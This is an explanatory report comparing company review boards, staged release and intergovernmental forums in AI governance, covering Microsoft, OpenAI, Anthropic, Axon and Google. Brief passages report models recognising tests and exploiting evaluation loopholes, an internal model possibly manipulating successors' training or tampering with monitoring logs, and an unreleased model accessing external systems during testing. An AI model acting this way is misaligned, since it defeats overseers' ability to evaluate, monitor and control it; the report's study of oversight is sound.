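# Company review, staged release and intergovernmental forums: what each can enforce in AI governance, and how to tell whether it works

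## What are the three mechanisms, and what would it mean for one to work?

AI governance covers the rules, institutions and habits through which people decide which AI systems to build, who may use them and for what. It includes legislation, but since the late 2010s companies and governments have also tried to restrain AI development through three mechanisms that need no new law: review bodies inside companies, release of a model in stages by the lab that built it, and international forums. Each has an early example from between 2016 and 2019.

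In company review, people inside a company assess an AI system, before or after its release, or a proposed sale. The reviewers may have the power only to advise, or also to set conditions or refuse approval. Eric Horvitz, the head of Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, founded the Aether Committee to do such reviews in 2016. Microsoft's 2020 statement *Our approach to responsible AI* described Aether's role as advising senior leadership. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, reviews of sensitive uses led Microsoft to decline some customer engagements and limit others.

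Staged release means making a model available in steps, by size, by group of users or by capability, instead of all at once. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-generating model. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish a much smaller version and hold back the full model, because people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI released larger versions over nine months, ending with the full model, which it announced in *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

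An intergovernmental forum is a standing body, or a series of meetings, that governments convene to agree on AI policy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 as part of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. They were the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and forty-two countries initially adopted them, including some outside the OECD (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The principles are not legally binding, but the OECD classes them as a political commitment that adherents should do their best to carry out. Later forums include the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the United Nations dialogue on AI.

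### Enforcement power

Each of the three mechanisms is a way for one person or organisation to influence what another does with an AI system. Enforcement power is the ability to make the other party act against its preference by refusing permission, cutting off access, imposing a penalty or damaging its reputation.

A manager who must sign off on a product launch can refuse permission, and so can a regulator. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which authorises medical devices that contain AI and can later recall them or withdraw the authorisation. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer's access. A court can impose a fine. Researchers can damage a company's reputation by publishing a scorecard of companies' conduct, though this only works on companies that care about their reputation.

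A body that can only give advice has no enforcement power, even if its advice is good. An executive who hears that a product is dangerous may cancel it, but because the advice was persuasive, not because the body could compel it. Since a body without enforcement power may still change what people do, and a body with plenty of it may never use it, we need separate evidence for whether a body has that power and what it achieves.

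Comparing such different institutions is easier if one puts the same questions to each. Rost did this for six arrangements, from the oversight of sentencing software in US courts to the promises of leading AI labs, using six questions from political theory about matters such as legitimacy and resilience. The resulting ratings are one analyst's judgments, but the shared questions let another analyst see exactly where to disagree. Five narrower questions suit the mechanisms here:

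1. Who decides? The people who study a system and the person who signs off on it are often different people.
2. Over whom? Microsoft's reviewers have no say over Google, and a lab that holds back its own model does not hold back its rivals' models. A forum mostly addresses governments, which then have to get companies to act.
3. At what point in the system's life? An objection before training begins can save the whole cost of the project. The same objection a year after release may come too late to matter.
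4. With what sanction? It helps here to borrow a distinction that Rost takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Holding someone to account requires information about their conduct, a body before which they must explain it, and consequences if the explanation is poor. A sanction that exists on paper is useless if nobody can find out about the breach.
5. Can anyone reverse the decision? This cuts both ways. If a chief executive can overrule a refusal next quarter, the refusal is weak. If nobody can undo a release, then the decision to release deserves more care than the decision to wait.

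### Weights, access and promises

For an AI model, the answer to the last question depends mainly on who holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training consists largely of adjusting these numbers until the model performs well. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

A company can keep a model's weights to itself and still sell access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, sets out a range of options. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next come use through an app and use through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the company's servers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, while it stays on those servers. In all of these arrangements,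 the company can monitor requests, close accounts and install a fix for everyone at once.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. It need not be fully open source, since developers often keep the training data and code private. Small companies and university researchers can study and adapt a model they could not afford to train, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone else. But malicious users can fine-tune away the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Websites that host the files can delete them, which stops casual users but not anyone who has already saved a copy. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, somebody may still steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

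Much of the rest of AI governance consists of written promises. In a safety framework, a company publishes which risks it tests for, which thresholds it sets and what it will do when a model reaches one. These promises are usually conditional. For example, if a model can give real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon, the company will add specified protections before release. In the version of Meta's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, the company will not release a model rated "high" risk and will stop developing one rated "critical". Under NVIDIA's framework, the riskiest models need approval from an independent committee, which is a form of company review.

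A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or state that carries no legal penalty of its own. In 2023 the White House obtained eight of them from 15 AI companies, on subjects such as testing and the security of model weights. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a forum convened by governments, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Such a framework can give a company's reviewers a threshold at which to delay a release or restrict it to fewer users, so a forum can support both company review and staged release. Each step from forum to release can fail even if the others succeed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this can happen: a company may sign and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or act in a way that outsiders cannot check. The paper also warns that a public promise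 can give the illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing.

### Compliance and effect

That last possibility can occur without any dishonesty. A hypothetical company, Larch, tests each new model to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. It started two years ago because its insurer insisted. At a summit, its chief executive promises that Larch will run such tests before every release. Over the following year, Larch releases four models and tests all four.

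Compliance is conduct that matches what someone promised, whatever caused it. Larch complied perfectly. The effect of a promise is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Larch's promise had no effect, because the insurer would have got its four tests anyway.

Suppose a competitor that has never tested anything makes the same promise, then releases four models and tests two. It has broken its promise half the time, but it has also run two tests it would not otherwise have run. On this measure, its promise had more effect than Larch's, even though Larch kept its promise better.

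Scholars of international law know the problem from treaties. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, an essay by the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, which measured countries' cuts in greenhouse gas emissions against their 1990 levels. Russia's emissions had fallen enormously when the Soviet economy collapsed, so it could meet its target with cuts made before the treaty existed. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a more general objection in the 1990s. They accepted that states mostly comply with international regulatory agreements with little enforcement, but denied that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. States choose which agreements to make, and if they mainly agree to things they were willing to do anyway, we would expect high compliance whether or not the agreements change anything.

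The same difficulty affects measurements of AI companies. Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company met them. One indicator asks whether a company does internal red-teaming, in which its own staff attack a system to find flaws. A company that had done this for years would get the same point as one that started because of the commitments. This is a reasonable way to score compliance, but it cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report afterwards on what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether they changed their behaviour.

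To measure a mechanism's effect, we need to estimate what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. If Y₁ is the number of tests Larch ran after promising and Y₀ is the number it would have run without the promise, the effect is Y₁ − Y₀. Anyone with access to Larch's records can count Y₁, but Y₀ has to be estimated because nobody can observe it.

Estimating Y₀ from what Larch did before its promise can understate or overstate the promise's effect. If a rival starts releasing models faster and the insurer loses interest, Larch's managers might drop the tests were it not for the chief executive's public promise. The number of tests would then stay flat, and the promise would appear to have no effect even though it was the only thing keeping the tests going. If testing instead doubles because a new law requires it, the increase could be wrongly attributed to the promise.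 Comparing Larch with companies that promised nothing is open to the same objection as the one about treaties, because the companies most willing to sign may already have been the most careful.

A mechanism might also change a company's conduct without making the public safer. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it acknowledged that some other researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the model. If one of them had published an equivalent the next day, OpenAI's restraint would have protected almost nobody. Marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues discuss for open-weight models, applies a counterfactual to harm directly. It is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Ten releases in a row could each add very little risk while the total grows a good deal, so a low marginal risk for each release does not show that the series is safe.

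In the sense that matters most, a mechanism works only if it changes what somebody does and that change reduces harm enough to justify the mechanism's drawbacks, which include delaying useful products. Evidence that behavior changed is usually easier to get than evidence that the change reduced harm enough.

### One model from training to worldwide use

Suppose a lab plans to train Heron, which it hopes will be a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time). Before training, the lab's reviewers can object to the whole project or set conditions, such as requiring engineers to remove material on dangerous pathogens from the training data. Staged release can't restrict anything yet because there is no model to release. An intergovernmental forum can affect the project only through something that happened earlier, such as a promise the lab made at a summit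 to set its risk thresholds in advance.

Training then occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The lab can halt the run, but at great expense. Once training finishes, the lab has to protect the weights from theft and decide who may use the model. Engineers refine Heron and test it against the thresholds in the lab's safety framework. The results may make Heron look safer than it is because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

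The lab's own staff are often the first users. They might use Heron to write code months before any customer hears of it. A release plan that governs only outside access does not cover this use, which leaves it to company review unless the law or an earlier commitment applies.

The lab next decides whether to release Heron. Reviewers with the power to refuse have their best opportunity at this point, because they have test results and no outsider has the model. If they approve a limited launch, the lab starts with trusted access, which is limited to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, and admits two hundred security researchers. It then opens the API to paying customers, and finally puts Heron in an app for everyone. Before each step, it can look at how people have used the model and decide to continue, wait or go back. Going back ends future use through the lab's servers, but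 it does not undo a fraud already committed with Heron's help or erase outputs that a rival has saved to train its own model.

The lab may later consider publishing Heron's weights. Doing so would end staged release for Heron, because the lab would have no further access to withhold. The reviewers could not recall the model, though they could apply what they learn to the next one.

If the lab keeps the weights, it still controls Heron as its use spreads around the world. If a government agency in another country asks to use Heron to decide who receives welfare payments, reviewers can refuse that sale or require a human official to make each decision. Governments can also use forums at this stage to agree on common rules for such uses or on sharing accident reports, then apply those agreements at home to the lab and its customers. When the lab eventually retires Heron and switches off the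 servers, people will go on running their own copies if it has published the weights.

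## Who inside a company can stop an AI system?

Companies differ in how much their reviewers can do without the agreement of the person who signs off. Microsoft has reviewed sensitive products and sales for long enough to show how cases reach reviewers, how reviewers handle them and who decides the hard ones. At OpenAI and Anthropic, which build frontier models, the most important decision is whether to release a model.

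### How a case reaches Microsoft's reviewers

In 2017 a working group of Microsoft's Aether Committee proposed three criteria for deciding which projects needed special scrutiny. They have hardly changed since, according to *Aether Committee*. A product or service counts as a sensitive use if its use or misuse has a significant probability of:

- causing someone significant physical or psychological injury
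- harming someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as their immigration status or their access to credit, housing, work or health care
- restricting human rights, such as privacy, freedom of movement or peaceful assembly.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) has an example for each: safety alert systems in industrial workplaces, systems that prioritise access to health care, and computer vision in public spaces that could restrict people's right to assemble.

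All three criteria concern what people might do with a system more than how it works. The same face-matching software can unlock a phone or pick a protester out of a crowd, so reviewers need to know the customer and the setting. The criteria also cover misuse, so a sales team can't avoid review by vouching for the customer's intentions.

Somebody still has to notice that a project might meet one of the criteria and submit it. Staff who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the cases in the year to June 2026. For Microsoft's much larger stream of ordinary generative AI releases, an employee answers a few factual questions and automatically receives the requirements that apply. Non-experts therefore don't have to judge the risk themselves, but a careless answer could leave a risky product with requirements that are too light. Microsoft says it has added quality checks on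 how requirements are assigned.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review committee, whose members have expertise in several fields, examines each case in detail and considers how it decided earlier ones. It then writes guidance for the product team and for the company. For example, if the committee had once approved a hospital triage tool on condition that a nurse confirm every ranking, the next team with a triage tool could expect the same condition. Following precedent saves time and makes it more awkward to quietly exempt a favoured product, but it can also repeat an early mistake in later cases. Outsiders would have difficulty spotting this because Microsoft publishes only selected case studies.

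While Aether ran the programme, the working group took novel or difficult cases to the main committee. If the committee could not settle the questions a case raised, Aether sent Microsoft's senior leadership a summary, often with several options and the trade-offs of each, and the executives made the decision.

### From a committee to an office

In 2019 Aether helped set up the Office of Responsible AI, and Microsoft moved the Sensitive Uses programme there. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, now leads the office, which also oversees the Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that turns Microsoft's general principles into requirements for teams that build or use AI.

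This separated advice from administration. Aether went back to advising senior leadership, the new Office of Responsible AI and engineers on emerging problems. Its expert groups studied pre-release versions of GPT-4 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and gave the product teams guidance months before general release. The Office of Responsible AI runs the review that a sensitive project must pass before deployment. Its reviewers can attach conditions, and the process allows them to hold a project back.

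Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, lead the Responsible AI Council, which sits above the office. The council meets quarterly and consists of corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. The responsible AI leaders also report to a committee of the board of directors, but Microsoft describes the committee's role as having visibility into progress, which is much weaker than approving decisions. The executives who can overrule the reviewers therefore include people whose divisions want to ship the products. They may still be careful, and sales might ignore a council on which it had no members. But the office keeps its power to refuse only as long as senior leadership supports it.

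A council that meets four times a year can review only a tiny share of cases. Microsoft's reviewers have handled more than 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019. More than 450 of them, almost a quarter, came between July 2025 and June 2026. Over the same 12 months, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or roughly ten every working day.

More than 30% of that year's Sensitive Uses cases involved AI agents and similar systems, which carry out tasks in several steps and may operate a computer on their own. Nearly 30% were custom systems for customers. Of those, about a fifth were for health care and life sciences and a tenth for financial services. The 2017 criteria still cover these cases because the criteria concern harm to people rather than any particular technique. Deciding what to require of an agent is harder, and in 2025 the office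 started a separate programme to give teams early guidance on abilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as memory and computer use.

These numbers are evidence that the process is busy. They count every submission equally, whether the reviewers blocked the project or approved it without changes.

### The facial-recognition sales

The best public evidence that Microsoft has turned down business comes from its executives' accounts. Horvitz told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University in 2018 that Aether's advice had already cut off significant sales, according to GeekWire. He said that in other deals Microsoft had written limits into the terms, including a ban on using the product for face recognition.

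Smith gave more detail at a Stanford conference in April 2019, which Reuters covered. A California law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to check the face of anyone they pulled over against a database of suspects. Microsoft refused because the software had learned mostly from pictures of white men and made more mistakes with women and minorities, so the police would have held more innocent people from those groups for questioning. Microsoft also declined to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, an organisation that rates political liberties, classed as not free. Smith was concerned about freedom of assembly there.

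Microsoft did agree to supply the technology to an American prison, after concluding that the setting was limited and that the system would make the prison safer. Anyone who thinks prisoners deserve the same protection from misidentification may find this reasoning unconvincing, but it is consistent with a review that judges each use of a technology rather than the technology itself.

Smith did not say which body inside Microsoft had made each decision, so the Sensitive Uses reviewers may not have made all three. In June 2020 Microsoft went further and said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law governing it. After that, salespeople with police customers could follow a rule instead of needing a new judgment each time. Customers could still ask another supplier.

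### OpenAI: advisers, executives and a board committee

Microsoft's reviewers mostly ask what a particular customer or product will do. A lab releasing a frontier model can't list the model's uses in advance, so it asks what the model could do if people misused it or if it acted on its own.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches High could make existing ways to cause severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model that reaches Critical could create new ways to cause severe harm, and OpenAI also promises safeguards during its development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

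Before OpenAI releases a model, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The group estimates the risk that remains after the safeguards and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group has no veto. It has influence because of its expertise and because rejecting a written warning is awkward.

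The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in 2024, with authority to delay launches. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, became its chair.

The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Because attorneys general supervise charities, OpenAI had to satisfy Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it is headquartered. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta signed a memorandum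 of understanding.

Under the agreed terms, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model is within the thresholds of OpenAI's own framework. Its chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve on the board. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

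On paper, the committee has the clearest power to refuse at either lab. It answers to the foundation's board, and at the time of the restructuring nearly all of that board's members also sat on the company's board. Unlike the Safety Advisory Group, the committee does not take part in the daily testing of models, so it relies on executives and staff to tell it when something is wrong.

Some of that staff work has since moved to other groups because OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news article. The framework's rules can survive a reorganisation, but the advisory group's recommendations depend on the quality of the reports it receives. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices match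 new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was preparing another version of the framework.

### Anthropic: two people decide

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the decision to two officers. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Specialists draft the report and other staff look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees.

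The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves individual development and deployment decisions and checks major contracts against the policy. The officer has more power than OpenAI's advisory group because the officer's approval is part of the decision. But the officer is an employee, and the policy has no procedure for a disagreement with the chief executive. An officer who rejected a launch the chief executive wanted would presumably have to appeal to the board.

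The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models. Requiring both approvals is sensible here because every lab in a race can make the same argument.

#### What would now trigger a pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a much simpler promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The policy matched required protections to levels of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe it as including a commitment to pause.

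Version 3.0 replaced this with conditions that depend on competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, it may leave the least careful ones to set the pace and lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

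Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which means one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
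- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If Anthropic were level with two rivals, one careful and one reckless, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would have strong protections. This is close to the situation that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. Even in the two situations the promises cover, somebody has to judge from outside what rivals can build and how well they protect it, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information.

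Anthropic may still pause whenever it wants. It made this explicit in April 2026, and the current version of its policy adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would sometimes make the world less safe, but the change weakens the position of anyone inside the company who wants to stop a model. Under the old policy, a reviewer could show that a threshold had been crossed without the required safeguard and that the company had promised to wait. In most circumstances, the reviewer now has to persuade the chief executive that waiting is wise.

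The research threshold covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also covers a doubling of the pace of AI progress, observed or expected, that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two statements are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. Neither statement obliges Anthropic to stop, since both of its promises to delay also depend on what competitors are doing.

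#### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's main power is to elect directors, which its trustees do through a special share. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. In the original design, they would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, and would receive advance notice of certain major board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). By October 2026 they were entitled to choose four of seven. However, one of those four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The Trust's directors would not be a majority until that seat was filled.

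Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned sale of shares to the public, keeps the Trust's right to elect and remove a majority of the board. It also creates a single share for the seven co-founders that will carry 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote that share, its votes will be split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders.

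Observers disagree about how much control this leaves the trustees. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) stresses that the Trust can stop company decisions, but criticises its lack of transparency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. In October its four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, so outsiders can't read the terms for removing its powers.

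The trustees have no vote on an ordinary release. They could elect directors who would replace the chief executive, but that is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. Their quicker powers are narrower. They can withhold approval from a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk, and since April 2026 they have been able to ask for an outside review.

### Who can overrule whom

| Body | Power over a release or sale | Who can overrule it |
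|---|---|---|
| Aether Committee, Microsoft | Advises | Executives can decline its advice |
| Office of Responsible AI, Microsoft | Sets conditions and can hold a project back | Senior leadership |
| Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI | Advises | The chief executive or a delegate |
| OpenAI leadership | Sets conditions and can refuse | The Safety and Security Committee |
| Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI Foundation | Sets conditions and can refuse | The foundation's board |
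| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Set conditions and can refuse | The board |
| Anthropic's board | Can refuse if the case rests on marginal risk; approves changes to the policy | The Trust, by replacing a majority of directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic | Can refuse if the case rests on marginal risk | Founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading |

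At both labs, executives who are also responsible for revenue make the routine decisions. People with less of a financial stake are less involved in the work and intervene less often. Either lab could give a veto to someone who is both independent and closely involved in testing, but neither has quite done so.

### Models that nobody outside can use

All these bodies can examine a model while only the company's own staff are using it, which is an advantage over staged release and intergovernmental forums.

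Internal use matters more as models do more of the AI research. Anthropic's policy describes how a model widely used inside a lab might manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence people use to judge their safety. A thief or a malicious employee could also misuse an internal version, which may have fewer restrictions than the public one.

Staged release doesn't cover a company's internal use of a model. A forum can ask governments or companies to promise care with internal models, but its delegates don't see the training schedule or the logs, and they may not know that the model exists. Company reviewers can know about the model, see its training schedule and logs, and work with colleagues who can switch it off. Some laws now cover internal models, and a few outside evaluators examine them, but both depend largely on what the company records and discloses.

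A company can pause its own AI training, as OpenAI did in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI said it was tightening the controls on its research systems because an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. A release plan or an agreement between governments would not have let anyone order that pause.

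Review of internal use is still looser than review of a launch. Someone can refuse to approve a launch before its date, but internal use tends to grow gradually, from a few engineers trying a model to whole teams relying on it, with no obvious moment to ask permission. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But if such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days from recognising the greater risk to publish an analysis, and staff may be using the model throughout. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

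Microsoft only recently wrote a chapter of its Standard covering AI that it deploys rather than develops, including other companies' applications used by its staff. OpenAI's framework covers the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions during internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, supports that addition but argues that the proposed safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees and models. Its reviewers would then rely partly on AI to detect AI misbehaviour, and Anthropic's policy warns that a capable model might tamper with such evidence.

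## What happens when review conflicts with the company's interests?

Reviewers' powers matter most when they want to stop something that executives want to sell, because companies usually lose little by granting smaller requests, such as a clearer warning label. We know about only a few such conflicts, mostly from leaks, resignations and lawsuits. In some, the company bypassed its reviewers, overruled them or disbanded them. In others, the reviewers approved something harmful, or the company gave them less time and fewer cases to review.

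### Going around the reviewers

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review frontier models before their first release. In a document for the Bletchley summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had established the process in 2021 and used it for several models, including GPT-4. The board reviewed the teams' reports on the risks they had found and how they had managed them.

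In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot, on users in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2024 that, from what he had heard, Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. In the same story, republished by the NZ Herald, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the test had used any OpenAI model and said a predecessor of the board had approved GPT-4 before Microsoft first released it in early 2023.

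Microsoft withdrew the denial after The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026, and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The investigation also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. In May, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI, testified that Microsoft had deployed the model before the board evaluated it. She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to have reliable habits before it built more powerful ones, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

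The test did produce a warning when a user in India complained about the chatbot in November 2022, three months before it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape its search engine (Fortune, 2023). If Kokotajlo is right, the safety board had a reason to delay the wider launch but let it go ahead. No public account mentions a penalty for skipping the board. OpenAI's side would have struggled to impose one, because OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power.

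A review board also loses control if executives misreport its decisions. According to Keach Hagey's book, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman once told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board, according to her testimony reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no.

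Murati and Campbell testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, who controls a competitor, xAI. That is a reason for caution about how his lawyers presented the evidence, but both women spoke under oath. Campbell also conceded that OpenAI probably took a better approach to safety than xAI.

### Overruling or dissolving a review body

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI Ethics Board of outside experts who could only advise. In spring 2022, the board considered a small pilot program for a drone armed with a Taser, to be used when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against it. Because members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, they also set out the controls a responsible program would need.

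On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, with AI-powered surveillance to activate them. Its AI ethics board had warned against real-time, persistent surveillance for years, and members had pleaded with Axon to hold back. Nine of the 13 members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

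Axon paused the drone and said it had meant the announcement to start a conversation, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). Its chief executive, Rick Smith, called it unfortunate that ethics board members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Barry Friedman, one of the nine who resigned, asked what the hurry was, since Axon would have nothing ready for a couple of years (Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* quotes both men).

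The resignations stopped the drone plan after the vote had failed to, though Axon also faced other pressure. The digital rights group EFF (2022), which had an employee on the board, also thanked the people who had complained on social media. It described the plan as thwarted "for now". Reilly reported in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that Axon later bought a military drone maker.

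Google dissolved its external AI council about a week after announcing it, before the council had met. In March 2019 the company named eight outsiders to the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year to discuss difficult questions under Google's AI principles. The council had no power to block a project. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member declined to serve. When it ended the council, Google told Vox that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

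Google abolished the council to avoid a public argument about its membership, not to protect a sale, since the council had not opposed any product. But a company that can abolish its review body in an afternoon for that reason could also do so over a recommendation that would cost it money.

#### The OpenAI board

OpenAI's nonprofit board had far more power than either of these bodies, because it could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which hindered its ability to do its job, as Fan and Nguyen recount in a law review article. The directors' announced complaint was about their ability to oversee the company, not about a particular release. Tasha McCauley, one of the four who voted to remove him, later testified that they doubted they were getting the information they needed to make decisions.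 One of their concerns was the unreviewed test in India, which McCauley had heard about informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

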